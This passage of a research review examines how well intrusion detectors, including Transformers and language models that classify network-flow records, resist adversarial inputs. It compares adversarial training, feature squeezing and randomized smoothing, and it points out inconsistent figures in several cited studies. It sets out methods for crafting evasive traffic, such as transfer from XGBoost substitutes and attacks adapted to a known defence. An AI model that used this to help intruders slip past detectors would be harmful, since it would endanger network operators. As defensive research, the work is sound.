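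Nayak trained versions that each lacked one component, which could have settled the matter, but tested them only on unaltered traffic. The area under the curve was 0.956 for the full version, 0.950 without adversarial training and 0.948 without the hidden-field task. These figures don't show how either reduced version would have performed at ε = 1.

The test attack may also have been very similar to the training attack. Both limited the largest change to any standardised field, but Nayak does not name the algorithm used in the robustness test. If it was PGD, as in training, the test shows that the model resists an attack it was trained on. LightGBM has no gradient for PGD to follow, so the attack on it must have worked differently or used inputs generated with another model.

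The drop in area is hard to convert into numbers of missed attacks or false alarms. Nayak does not report the share of attacks in the data, which equals the area that guessing would give. Mukhef, Ali and Ibrahim (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Network IDS (Structured Data)*, list a version of ToN_IoT in which 64% of the flows are attacks. If the share of attack windows in the ThreatFormer-IDS test was similar, guessing would give an area of about 0.64, only a little below the plain Transformer's 0.736 at ε = 1.

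Some of the figures for unaltered traffic contradict one another. ThreatFormer-IDS reportedly catches 95% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.49%, but only 91% at a rate of 1%. That is impossible, because lowering the threshold produces more alarms and can never reduce the number of attacks caught. The ten models in the main comparison also have the same standard deviations over five runs, ±0.003 for the precision-recall area and ±0.006 for recall, which is very unlikely in real runs of ten different models. The paper's robustness figures also call for caution until somebody repeats the experiment.

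Alhadad and Nickray (2025), in *A Transformer-Based Intrusion Detection Approach with Fast Gradient Sign Method Adversarial Training*, isolated the effect of adversarial training better. They trained the same 7.9-million-parameter Transformer on NSL-KDD with four values of λ. With ordinary training (λ = 0), its accuracy on records altered by FGSM was 96.81%. Accuracy rose to 99.12% at λ = 0.25, 99.56% at 0.5 and 99.89% at 0.75.

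However, the attack did little damage even to the undefended Transformer, which lost less than three points. The formula in the study limits each change to 0.015 on fields scaled from 0 to 1. The defended model was also trained and tested on the same attack, with the same budget. Alhadad and Nickray did not test it with PGD, which would have shown whether it had learned a more general defence.

The comparison also seems to mix two sets of records. No whole number of errors among the 2,519 test records gives the undefended model's exact score of 96.8145%, but 321 errors among 10,077 records does, and the accuracies on the training data fit the same total. So the 96.81% probably comes from altered training records, while the 99.56% matches the 11 errors counted in the test set. Alhadad and Nickray's abstract gives a slightly lower figure for the defended model, 99.46%, which also fits 10,077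 records and is probably the right one to compare with 96.81%. The improvement is then 2.65 points, nearly the same as before, but on records that the model had seen in training.

At λ = 0.75, the model scored 99.89% on altered records and 99.47% on the unaltered training data, so the attack seems to have made the records easier to classify. FGSM uses the true label to choose the direction of each change, so a model that trains on many such changes can learn to infer the label from the change itself. Its accuracy under FGSM then overstates its resistance to other attacks.

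Mukhef and colleagues designed a more realistic test of TabTransformer, an existing Transformer for tabular data. Their program rejected any altered record that broke rules about network traffic: some fields could not change, counts had to stay whole numbers, and a connection could not have more packets than bytes. They trained the model on several kinds of attack, starting with small perturbation budgets. At a budget of ε = 0.5, adversarial training reduced the white-box attack success rate from 27% to 15%. For attackers who could only query the model or transfer inputs from another one, the rate fell from 16% to 8%.

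These would be the most useful results on Transformers if they were reliable. But Mukhef and colleagues also report that the undefended model's accuracy fell by only 6.6 points at the same budget, from 99.1% to 92.5%. They define the success rate as the share of initially detected attacks that the model then misses. If that rate was 27%, attacks can have made up no more than about a quarter of the test records, but they make up two thirds of the flows in the collection of datasets that the paper describes. The robustness figures are also suspiciously round and lack the confidence intervals promised in the methods section.

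Cheng (2025), in *Deep Learning-Driven Intrusion Detection and Defense Mechanisms*, reports smaller gains, but it is unclear whether they were measured. In the abstract, Cheng writes that adversarial training can partly restore a Transformer's accuracy, "drawn from trends in vision models", which suggests that the gains were inferred from image research. But the body of the paper presents the figures as results from Cheng's own experiments. At ε = 0.1, accuracy falls from about 99% to about 90% under FGSM and 85% under PGD. After training on FGSM inputs, it falls only to about 95% under FGSM.

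Cheng gives most of these figures only as approximations, and they are inconsistent. Cheng reports that about 45% of the attacks the undefended model had detected went undetected under FGSM, which would leave its recall at a little over 50%. But in the next paragraph, Cheng reports that it still detected more than 90% of intrusions. Cheng also compares the results with the drop in accuracy seen in image models, but cites a paper on sensors that detect falls in elderly people. The experiments may have taken place, but Cheng's paper is poor evidence for any particular number. At best, it repeats the pattern in Alhadad and Nickray's study, where a model trained on FGSM inputs did better against FGSM.

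González-Ramos, Abril and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness evaluation of hybrid CNN-LSTM-transformer NIDS on evolving threats*, used a stronger set of attacks. They ran FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack with budgets up to ε = 0.05 on UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS2017 and CICIoT2023, a dataset of attacks on connected devices. Their detector combines a Transformer with a convolutional network, which picks up local patterns, and a recurrent network. It separated attacks from benign traffic with 94.20% accuracy on unaltered UNSW-NB15 records. They also compared their method with PGD training to measure the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but the abstract gives no figures for either. Because the detector is a hybrid, even a good result would not show how much the Transformer contributed.

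### A fixed set of adversarial records

Madry's form of adversarial training needs gradients, which decision trees do not have. Li therefore used a simpler version with LightGBM, adding adversarial records to the training data until they made up 25% of it. On RT-IoT2022, the attack success rate fell by 97–98% at budgets (ε) of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30. On HIKARI-2021, it fell by 98–100%, including a drop from 0.329 to zero at ε = 0.05. Using 50% adversarial records gave the same results.

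A fall of 97–100% is far larger than any reported in the Transformer studies, but the defence also faced a much easier test. The attacker crafted inputs on a substitute tree-based model, XGBoost, transferred them to LightGBM, and did not adjust to the defence. If the adversarial records used for training and testing were both crafted on XGBoost, which seems likely, LightGBM could learn to recognise the changes typical of attacks on that model. PGD training gives the model a harder task because it generates new attacks against the current model after every update.

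Li did not repeat the experiment on a language-model detector, which would require writing the altered records out as text and fine-tuning the model on them. The LightGBM result is weak evidence of what would happen, because another defence in the same study, rounding the input values, worked much better on LightGBM than on the two language models tested.

### The cost in computation and clean accuracy

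Heydari and Nyarko measured 18.43 seconds for adversarial training and 11.54 seconds for ordinary training, an increase of 60%. That is much less than the elevenfold increase in gradient computations that ten-step PGD requires. They do not report the number of steps in training, so they may have used fewer than in the test. With such a small network, much of the time may also have gone to other work, such as loading data. Computing gradients takes up most of a large language model's training time, so adversarial training could lengthen training for a language-model detector by a factor much closer to eleven. LARAR adds about 18% overhead to the adversarial training it builds on.

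The expected loss of clean accuracy hardly appears in these studies.

| Study | Model and measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heydari and Nyarko | Feedforward network, accuracy | 78.56% | 86.04% |
| Nasir and colleagues | Feedforward network, accuracy | 94.23% | 94.88% |
| Alhadad and Nickray | Transformer with λ = 0.5, accuracy | 99.44% | 99.60% |
| Mukhef and colleagues | TabTransformer, accuracy | 99.1% | 98.9% |
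| Nayak | ThreatFormer-IDS, precision-recall area | 0.950 | 0.956 |
| Li | LightGBM on RT-IoT2022, F1 | 0.947 | 0.957 |
| Li | LightGBM on HIKARI-2021, F1 | 0.964 | 0.964 |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much. Alhadad and Nickray's Transformer gained by making 10 errors instead of 14 on the test set, and with λ = 0.75 it made 18. The two networks that Nasir and colleagues compared also differed in size. The large gain in the first row probably comes more from the low score of the network with ordinary training than from adversarial training, since a similar network in the second row reached 94%.

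A real loss of accuracy on unmodified traffic might not show up in these tests, for at least two reasons. With a very small perturbation budget, the model can keep using almost all its weakly predictive features. The benchmarks may also be too easy, because random splits leave near-copies of training records in the test data, and a model can recognise these even after giving up many of those features. The features might matter more on traffic from another network.

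Accuracy can also hide an increase in false alarms. In the study by Heydari and Nyarko, the adversarially trained network had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.83 on unaltered records. If 61.3% of the records were attacks, it raised false alarms on about 32% of the benign ones, compared with about 23% for the same network with ordinary training and 6% for the Transformer. On a network with a million flow records a day, almost all of them benign, the adversarially trained detector would raise more than 300,000 false alarms daily. An operator could reduce that number by raising the detection threshold, but the detector would then miss more attacks, and its resistance to adversarial inputs would have to be tested again.

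### Attackers who know the defence

A defence may look strong only because the attack used to test it did not account for it. Adversarial training builds the defence into the model, so a white-box attack on the trained model takes some account of the defence by using the defended network's gradients. This test is fair only if those gradients lead to input changes that make the detector fail.

A gradient-based attack can fail even when a harmful change exists within the budget, because the loss can be flat or jagged close to a record, leaving the gradient with no useful direction. Researchers call this gradient masking. It is a particular risk with FGSM training, which can produce a model that withstands nearly every single-step attack but fails under PGD. Heydari and Nyarko cite research on this problem, known as catastrophic overfitting. The tests on the FGSM-trained Transformers used FGSM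 again, so their results don't rule it out.

The two UNSW-NB15 studies use a gradient alignment term. Nasir and colleagues explain that attacks rely on strong gradients and that aligning the gradients makes attacks harder. The term might do this by making the model more stable, or it might only make the gradients less informative. An attack that needs no gradients would help distinguish these possibilities. Heydari and Nyarko acknowledge that they did not try one or test their network against attackers who optimise specifically against its defences.

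The published results already contain some warning signs. PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM at the same budget, since it can take FGSM's single step and then improve on it. Both UNSW-NB15 studies found the reverse with their adversarially trained networks. At ε = 0.15, Heydari and Nyarko measured 83.70% accuracy under PGD and 80.49% under FGSM. At ε = 0.3, Nasir and colleagues measured 28.70% under PGD and 27.00% under FGSM for their baseline, and LARAR showed the same pattern.

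The likely cause in both studies is that PGD's steps were too short. Nasir and colleagues also used ten steps of 0.01, but started from a random point up to 0.3 away from the original record. A field that started 0.3 below its original value could get no higher than 0.2 below it, even if the most harmful value was 0.3 above. Longer steps and several starting points would cover more of the permitted range and would probably reduce accuracy below the published figures.

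The attacker's obvious response to Li's LightGBM detector would be to train a new substitute on data that includes the adversarial records. The zero success rate on HIKARI-2021 does not cover inputs from such a substitute. Cheng gives the Carlini-Wagner method as an example of an adaptive attack but reports no figures for it. It is a general-purpose attack, and becomes adaptive only if someone redesigns it for the defence being tested. González-Ramos and colleagues used AutoAttack, which is a much better check for gradient masking than PGD alone but is also a fixed set of attacks. Nayak leaves adaptive attacks and changes that obey network protocols to future work.

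An attacker who knows the defence can also choose changes that the training did not cover. Heydari and Nyarko trained their model with changes of up to 0.2 standard deviations in every field. If the standard deviation of the byte count is 20,000 bytes, sending an extra 50,000 bytes changes it by 2.5 standard deviations, more than 12 times the largest change used in training. None of these studies trained a Transformer on small changes and then tested it against large changes to a few features that an attacker can control.

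## Transfer tests on language-model detectors

An attacker who cannot inspect or query a language-model detector can craft adversarial inputs on a substitute model and hope they transfer to the detector. Li tested this on seven open language models (Gemma2-9B, LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi3-Mini and three sizes of Qwen3) that classified flow records written out as text. Li also tested the same altered records on two conventional detectors, LightGBM and a small feedforward neural network. The attacks often succeeded against the language models, but whether those models did worse than LightGBM depended on the dataset and on how Li searched for harmful changes.

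### Crafting the inputs on XGBoost

For each of five datasets, Li trained an XGBoost substitute on the same training data as the targets. Li then drew 500 records per class and changed only the fields that the sender can set directly, each by up to ε. A program converted the altered records into prompts for the language models.

Li used three search methods. The first is a version of PGD. XGBoost's decision trees have no gradient, so the program estimates one by raising each controllable field in turn by a thousandth of its range and measuring the change in the model's loss. It then changes all these fields at once, and repeats the process 20 times. The second method, natural evolution strategies (NES), makes small random changes to all the controllable fields together and uses the results to estimate which directions raise the loss. The third, a greedy method, changes one field at a time,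 always the one that raises the loss most.

Some of the supposedly targeted changes in the PGD version may be random. This version estimates a slope by increasing a field slightly, but a tree's output changes only when the field crosses a threshold, such as 2,000 bytes. The estimated slope is therefore often zero, and the field stays at its starting value, which Li's attack sets at random within the budget.

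These are the attack success rates for the PGD version, averaged over five budgets from ε = 0.01 to 0.50. The language-model column covers the 27 model-dataset pairs that reached Li's minimum macro-F1 of 0.45.

| Dataset | Language models | LightGBM | Neural network | Average of LightGBM and neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.691 | 0.478 | 0.222 | 0.350 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.540 | 0.075 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
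| HIKARI-2021 | 0.308 | 0.441 | 0.039 | 0.240 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.286 | 0.320 | 0.009 | 0.165 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.293 | 0.327 | 0.064 | 0.196 |

The language models did worse than LightGBM on CIC-IDS-2018 and much worse on RT-IoT2022, but better on HIKARI-2021. Li called the rates on the other two datasets comparable.

Attack success rates were high even for accurate classifiers. On RT-IoT2022, Gemma2-9B had a macro-F1 of 0.96 on unaltered records, the highest of the seven models, but the attack overturned half of its correct answers. When Li kept only the 15 pairs with a macro-F1 of at least 0.70, the language models remained more vulnerable than LightGBM on RT-IoT2022 and CIC-IDS-2018.

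The sevenfold gap on RT-IoT2022 is less certain, because Li gives two incompatible rates for LightGBM. In the main comparison, at ε = 0.05, the language models' rate is 8.3 times LightGBM's, which implies a rate of about 0.06 for LightGBM. In a later test of defences at the same ε, the undefended LightGBM has a rate of 0.148, which would make the gap three- to fourfold.

### The choice of comparison

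Li also compares the language models with the average of LightGBM and the neural network. The language models are more vulnerable than this average on all five datasets, but the average is misleading because the attack had so little effect on the neural network. On HIKARI-2021, the two conventional detectors average 0.240, below the language models' 0.308, even though LightGBM did much worse than the language models. The comparison's p-value of 0.031 adds little, because a one-sided test on five datasets gives that value whenever all five differences are in the same direction.

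The neural network's low rates are probably due to the use of XGBoost as the substitute, since changes that push a record across XGBoost's thresholds may do little to a model that has none. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) used a neural network as the substitute instead and tried the inputs on 14 other conventional detectors. On a mixture of altered and unaltered attacks, the recall of a second neural network fell from 0.91 to 0.80. LightGBM's fell by the same amount, from 0.98 to 0.87, and a random forest's fell from 0.97 to 0.65. Li also crafted some inputs on a neural network, but tried them only on the language models.

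A mismatch with the substitute cannot be the whole explanation, though. Li measured how often each detector gave the same label as the XGBoost substitute on unaltered records. The neural network agreed on more than 70% of records in every dataset and the language models on only 25–68%, yet the attacks transferred far better to the language models. The agreement figures for the language models are doubtful, however, because four of these models had a macro-F1 of 0.99 on HIKARI-2021 and should have agreed with any reasonably accurate substitute on most of its records.

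The ranking also changes with the search method. Averaging Li's results for the individual models gives these success rates for the other two methods:

| Dataset | NES, language models | NES, LightGBM | Greedy, language models | Greedy, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
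| NSL-KDD | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

With NES, LightGBM did clearly worse than the language models on three datasets, including the two where Li found near parity. A real attacker would use whichever method worked best against the target. When each model is judged by the attack that worked best against it, the language models did much worse than LightGBM only on RT-IoT2022.

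The greedy method did worse than the other two against every language model. Li attributes this to the method exploiting details of XGBoost's decision boundary that other models do not share. It beat the PGD version only against LightGBM on CIC-IDS-2018, where LightGBM and XGBoost agreed on 98% of the unaltered records.

### Which errors count as success

Li's main rate pools missed attacks, false alarms and confusion between attack types, but only missed attacks let an intruder go undetected. For attack records alone, Li reports mean rates of 0.78 on CIC-IDS-2018, 0.64 on RT-IoT2022, 0.57 on HIKARI-2021, 0.41 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.39 on NSL-KDD. All five exceed the pooled rates, so benign records must have changed label less often than attack records, and false alarms do not explain the high pooled rates.

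But the attack-only rate still includes cases where the model mistakes one attack type for another. Li's version of RT-IoT2022 has five labels. If one of them is benign and the errors were spread evenly over the four wrong labels, only 16% of the detected attacks would then escape, a quarter of the 64% that changed label. The real share could be anywhere from 0 to 64%. Some of the errors may also be answers that match no label, and whether a working detector would raise an alarm for these depends on the software around the model.

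Alatawi avoids this ambiguity by counting a success only when the detector labels an altered attack as normal. But the study tested no Transformer detectors, so it cannot fill the gap in Li's results.

### Random changes, JSON and decimals

If the attack works by finding changes that mislead the model, it should do much better than random changes within the same budget. Li tested this with LLaMA3-8B at ε = 0.15. On RT-IoT2022, changes crafted on XGBoost had a success rate of 0.607, compared with 0.452 for random changes to the same fields. The crafted changes did better in all three runs, so targeting helped, but random changes achieved about three quarters of the same success without any knowledge of the detector or its training data.

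LLaMA3-8B may be an extreme case. On RT-IoT2022, it had the lowest macro-F1 of the seven models, 0.63, and the highest attack success rate. Random changes might affect Gemma2-9B much less.

Li repeated the control on HIKARI-2021, where crafted changes succeeded at a rate of 0.126 and random ones at 0.089. These figures are hard to interpret because the same model on the same dataset has a success rate of 0.458 in the main results. The main figure is an average over budgets, which is unlikely to explain such a large difference because success rates against language models on HIKARI-2021 rose only moderately with the budget.

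When Li then wrote the records as JSON, a structured text format, the crafted changes lost their advantage. Random changes did slightly better on RT-IoT2022, by 0.015, and clearly better on HIKARI-2021, by 0.120. XGBoost, the substitute, uses only the numbers, so the change of format could not have affected how well the inputs worked against it.

Li interprets the result in the ordinary format as evidence that XGBoost and the language model rely on the same fields. Li argues that the reversal is expected for a model trained on the ordinary format, but lists LLaMA3-8B among the models without fine-tuning. If the model relies on different fields when the punctuation changes, that is itself a kind of instability.

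Several other results suggest that the language models are generally unstable. Raising the budget fiftyfold, from ε = 0.01 to 0.50, increased the success rate only from 0.466 to 0.583 on RT-IoT2022 and from 0.274 to 0.289 on NSL-KDD. Inputs crafted on XGBoost, a neural network and logistic regression also had similar mean success rates across eight model-dataset pairs (0.501, 0.496 and 0.505). Such different substitutes should not have done equally well if success depended on imitating the target closely. In the study of randomized smoothing, Li also found that language models trained only on clean records were unstable when random noise altered the controllable fields.

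The fractional packet counts in Li's altered prompts may add to the problem. Li's rounding test on NSL-KDD suggests that about a quarter of the successful attacks at budgets of 0.15 and above depended on these impossible values. Li did not repeat the test on RT-IoT2022 or CIC-IDS-2018, where success rates were highest.

The greedy method, which concentrates on the fields most important to XGBoost, succeeded against the language models only 0.5% of the time on RT-IoT2022. The PGD version and NES can change all 27 of that dataset's controllable fields at once. The language models may tolerate changes to a few numbers but give wrong answers when most of the numbers change together.

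For an operator, general instability is in some ways worse than vulnerability to targeted deception. An attacker would not need a substitute model, and ordinary variations in traffic could cause errors with no attacker present. But an intruder who makes random changes cannot choose which wrong label the detector gives, and each failed attempt may raise an alarm. The random-change control does not rule out some targeted deception, since crafted changes did better than random ones on RT-IoT2022 in the ordinary format. A better attack might increase that difference, particularly if the estimated gradients were as poor as the method suggests.

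### Number tokens, attention and a missing experiment

Li offers two hypotheses for the language models' weakness on CIC-IDS-2018 and RT-IoT2022. One is that a small change to a record may become a large change to the model's input, because language models split text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or short strings of digits. GPT-4o, for example, splits 0.1875 into four tokens: "0", ".", "187" and "5". Raising a byte count from 1,024 to 1,100 is a small numerical change, but it can replace several tokens.

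The other explanation is that attention connects every field to every other, so a change to one can affect them all, and the effect can grow from layer to layer. A decision tree, by contrast, compares one field at a time with a threshold. If the threshold is 2,000 bytes, a rise from 1,024 to 1,900 has no effect at that point in the tree.

Under both explanations, language models should be more vulnerable than LightGBM on every dataset, which makes the HIKARI-2021 result hard to explain. Li suggests that the controllable fields in that dataset may line up unusually well with LightGBM's thresholds, so that the same change crosses many of them at once. This is plausible, but Li proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it.

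Separating the two explanations would require training the same Transformer twice on the same records, once with the numbers fed in directly and once with them written out as text. The tokens would be the likely cause if the attack transferred well only to the text version, while attention or some other part of the design would be a better candidate if it transferred equally well to both. Li did not run this experiment. LightGBM cannot stand in for the numerical version because it also differs from a language model in almost every other way.

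*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) gives some indirect evidence from outside intrusion detection. It tested Transformers that take numbers directly, using a dataset of phishing and legitimate web addresses. Adversarial inputs crafted on XGBoost, a tree-based model, reduced accuracy on the class the attacker was trying to disguise from 97.0% to 62.5% for TabPFNv2, a Transformer pretrained on synthetic tables, and from 93.6% to 75.9% for TabTransformer. A random forest's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 78.8%. Attacks can therefore transfer from trees to Transformers even when numbers are not turned into tokens. The effect again varied with the data, and TabTransformer lost only 2.5 points on hospital records. Djilani and colleagues did not test a text version of the same models, so tokens could still make the problem worse.

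Language models seem to have more difficulty with tables that have many columns than with values that have many digits. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a table of labelled examples in a prompt and asked it to classify new rows. Rounding the values to one decimal place instead of eight made no difference to its accuracy. But across 31 datasets, the language model was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as columns were added.

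This experiment measured accuracy on unaltered data, so it does not show how a model responds when someone changes a value. The number of columns does not explain Li's results either, since the attack worked best on CIC-IDS-2018, which had only 25 columns, and much less well on HIKARI-2021, which had 82.

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, provide better evidence of general instability. They asked language models to predict a number from ten variables, then made changes that should not affect the prediction. Renaming the variables changed GPT-4o-mini's average error by as much as 82% when the model learned only from examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning, renaming changed the error by only about 2%, but switching to JSON still changed it by up to 24%. This makes Li's reversal under JSON less surprising.

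Liu and colleagues also examined attention in an open model and found that values near the beginning or end of an example received more attention than those in the middle. A field's influence may therefore depend partly on its position in the prompt. This differs from Li's idea that attention spreads a change across all the fields.

Research on images points the other way. In *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2023; a different Li) crafted adversarial images on each of six models (one Transformer, two convolutional networks and three hybrids) and tested each set on the other five. They used only images that all six models had classified correctly, and allowed PGD to change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. For each model, they combined the rates at which the other models' images fooled it into a normalised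 score. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the Transformer scored 0.30, the hybrids averaged 0.60 and the convolutional networks averaged 0.96.

The Transformer was also the hardest target on the other two image datasets, though less clearly on one of them. Li and colleagues recommend Transformers as the default defence against transfer attacks, but acknowledge that extending the finding to intrusion detection needs more work. The test included only one pure Transformer, so its training or size may also have contributed to the result. Still, the result makes it unlikely that attention always amplifies small changes. An image Transformer takes in colour values as numbers, so the contrast is compatible with number tokens being the problem, but equally with some other difference between photographs and flow records.

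A text-based intrusion detector can also resist altered records better than a tree model. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on UNSW-NB15 flow records written out as text. They disguised attacks by moving 23 of the 29 fields part of the way towards the average benign record. They left the benign records unaltered, so the false-positive rates stayed at 0.8% for RoBERTa and 0.6% for XGBoost. When the fields were moved halfway, F1 was 0.945 for RoBERTa and 0.772 for XGBoost, which implies that RoBERTa missed about 10% of the attacks and XGBoost about 37%. When they were moved a fifth of the way, RoBERTa missed about 6% and XGBoost 55%.

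Atif and Ali suggest that the text format helped RoBERTa by preserving patterns, such as field names and order, that numerical changes disturb less. This is almost the opposite of Li's hypothesis about tokens. But they trained RoBERTa only once, and they did not craft the changes on a substitute model, so the experiment does not test transfer. XGBoost's F1 also rose and fell as the records moved closer to the benign average, so its weakness may be specific to changes in that direction. RoBERTa was far from stable in other conditions. When trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CIC-IDS-2018 traffic with no adversarial changes, it labelled 78% of benign records as attacks, compared with 27% for XGBoost.

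## Rounding and random noise at the input

Besides adversarial training, a developer can defend a detector by changing the input before the model classifies it. Feature squeezing rounds input values to coarser steps so that small changes disappear. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority label, which can guarantee that the label stays the same for any change within a stated radius. Li tested both on language-model detectors and found that rounding hardly helped. After extra training, smoothing produced guarantees for most test records, but they leave out some changes that a real sender can make, and computing them takes far too much computation for live traffic.

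### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing with a step of δ rounds each scaled value to the nearest multiple of δ. If byte counts run from 0 to 100,000, a step of 0.05 is 5,000 bytes, so a count of 1,024 bytes rounds to 0. If an attacker raises that count to 2,000, the model's input stays the same. But raising it to 2,600 makes it round to 5,000, which more than triples the attacker's change. A change of a full step or more always alters the model's input.

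Li rounded the controllable fields and tested this defence first on LightGBM, using adversarial inputs crafted on XGBoost at ε = 0.05. A rounding step of 0.05 cut the attack success rate from 0.148 to 0.059 on RT-IoT2022 and from 0.405 to 0.174 on HIKARI-2021, reductions of 60% and 57%. Rounding can move an altered value back across the LightGBM threshold it had crossed. A step of 0.01 cut the rate by at most 7%, because it is too fine to erase most changes of up to 0.05. Li instead says that changes smaller than the step survive, but those are the changes that rounding can erase.

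Coarser rounding also erases differences that the detector uses. On RT-IoT2022, the 0.05 step lowered LightGBM's F1 on unaltered records from 0.947 to 0.920. A step of 0.10 cut attack success by 60–69%, not much more than the 0.05 step, but F1 on HIKARI-2021 fell from 0.964 to 0.519. With a step of 0.10, every connection in the byte-count example that sent fewer than 5,000 bytes would have the same value in that field.

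The two language models gained much less from the 0.05 step.

| Model and dataset | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B on RT-IoT2022 | 6.8% lower | 12.8% lower |
| LLaMA3-8B on HIKARI-2021 | 14% higher | 2% lower |

The increase for LLaMA3-8B was from 0.396 to 0.452, averaged over three runs. Li suggests that rounding stops values from crossing LightGBM's thresholds but does not necessarily prevent errors once the values become tokens. Another possibility is that rounding itself causes errors in the language models. It moves almost every controllable field by up to half a step, and random changes to those fields were enough to overturn many of LLaMA3-8B's answers on RT-IoT2022. The paper does not report the language models' accuracy on rounded records that had not been attacked, which would have tested this. It also does not describe fine-tuning the models on rounded records,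 which might have reduced these errors.

Li's attack also did not account for the rounding. An attacker who knew the step size could favour changes that rounding would not remove, so even the LightGBM result probably overstates how well rounding works.

*SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) compares ten defences, including feature squeezing and the addition of Gaussian noise, against nine attacks. No defence was best against every attack, and the paper proposes a second model that chooses a defence for each record. The detector was an ordinary deep neural network, so the ranking of defences may not apply to Transformers.

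### How noisy copies produce a guarantee

Adding noise to a record once may disrupt an attack, but it provides no guarantee. Randomized smoothing provides one by measuring how consistently the detector classifies the record under different samples of noise.

In Li's version, the program first makes 20 copies of the record and adds random noise to each field, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The detector labels the copies, and the most common label becomes the candidate. The program then makes 200 new noisy copies and counts how many get the candidate label. Reusing the first 20 would overstate the support for a label that was the most common partly by chance.

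Let p be the probability that the detector gives a noisy copy the candidate label. If an attacker moves the record by a straight-line distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies may cross into a region where the detector gives a different label. The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the change. The probability of the candidate label then falls to

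Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. The candidate keeps its majority as long as this probability is above one half, which is true for every r smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that this radius is tight, meaning that nobody can guarantee a larger one without further information about the classifier. The result holds for any classifier, including a language model too complicated to analyse.

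The program estimates p from a sample, so it uses a lower confidence bound. This is the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability α, which Li sets at 0.001. If all 200 copies get the same label, the bound satisfies p²⁰⁰ = 0.001, which gives about 0.966. With σ = 0.25, the radius is then 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.966), or about 0.456. No record can get a larger radius at these settings. If 180 copies agree, the bound drops to about 0.82 and the radius to about 0.23. If fewer than 123 agree, the bound is no higher than one half and the program abstains.

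Using 1,000 copies would raise the maximum radius only to 0.616. When Li made this change, certified accuracy rose by 1.2 points on average and by 4.1 at most.

The guarantee is that the majority label will stay the same, whether or not it is correct. An attack that the detector labels benign can also have a large radius. Li fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on HIKARI-2021 and tested it on the three classes that dataset shares with CIC-IDS-2018. The model never abstained, but it labelled only 33.3% of the records correctly, the same score it would have got by giving every record one label. Certified accuracy therefore counts a record only if the label is correct and the guarantee reaches the stated radius, and abstentions count as failures.

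### Fine-tuning on noisy records

Li's Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing (July 2026) adds noise only to the controllable features of a record. Li tested it on LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B with 40 records per class (fewer for one rare class). The initial results, with ordinary fine-tuning, were poor. At a radius of 0.05, the two models' certified accuracy was 21% and 14% on CIC-IDS-2018, which has four classes, and 33% and 57% on HIKARI-2021, which has three.

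The noise can be severe. If a byte count ranging from 0 to 100,000 is scaled to between 0 and 1, σ = 0.25 corresponds to 25,000 bytes. About 48% of the noisy copies of a connection that sent 1,024 bytes would have a negative count, which the program would raise to zero, and many others would have counts in the tens of thousands. There is little reason to expect a model that wasn't trained on such records to label them consistently.

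For noise-augmented fine-tuning, Li added two noisy copies of each training record, with the same label, which tripled the size of the training set. Certified accuracy rose to 76% for LLaMA3-8B and 68% for Qwen3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018, and to 82% and 100% on HIKARI-2021. Ordinary accuracy seems to have fallen only slightly on CIC-IDS-2018, where the majority vote classified 82% and 79% of the records correctly, compared with about 84% for a model fine-tuned on unaltered records.

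The same method failed on RT-IoT2022, with certified accuracy of 4% and 10%. LLaMA3-8B's majority label was right for only 36% of the records, and the program abstained on 78%. Li then doubled the number of noisy copies to four per record, and certified accuracy rose to 76% and 69%. But on CIC-IDS-2018, the same change lowered LLaMA3-8B's certified accuracy from 76% to 61%. Li fine-tuned each model only once, so chance variation between training runs could explain some of these differences. A developer would still have to choose the number of copies for each network, using validation data.

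Noise-augmented fine-tuning may matter more than the majority vote. Li also tested the noise-trained models against adversarial inputs crafted on XGBoost, with and without a majority vote over 20 noisy copies. On CIC-IDS-2018, the vote lowered the attack success rate to 8.6%, a reduction of 7.4 points at one budget and 10.5 at the other, which implies rates of about 16% and 19% without the vote. In the companion study, language models had an average rate of 69% on this dataset, and the two that Li had fine-tuned on ordinary records had rates of 74% and 77%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different test samples and models, but it suggests that noise-augmented fine-tuning accounted for most of the reduction. Without the vote, a detector with that training needs only one model call per record. The attacker in this test did not adapt to the defence.

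### The 72-point gap and the fairer comparison

Standard randomized smoothing adds noise to every field. Li argues that this wastes effort on fields the attacker cannot set, and reports that limiting the noise to controllable fields raised LLaMA3-8B's certified accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018 from 4% to 76%. Most of this gap arose because the model was trained with noise only in the controllable fields, so records with noise in every field were unlike its training data. The smoothed model abstained on 68% of those records, compared with 8% when the noise was limited to controllable fields.

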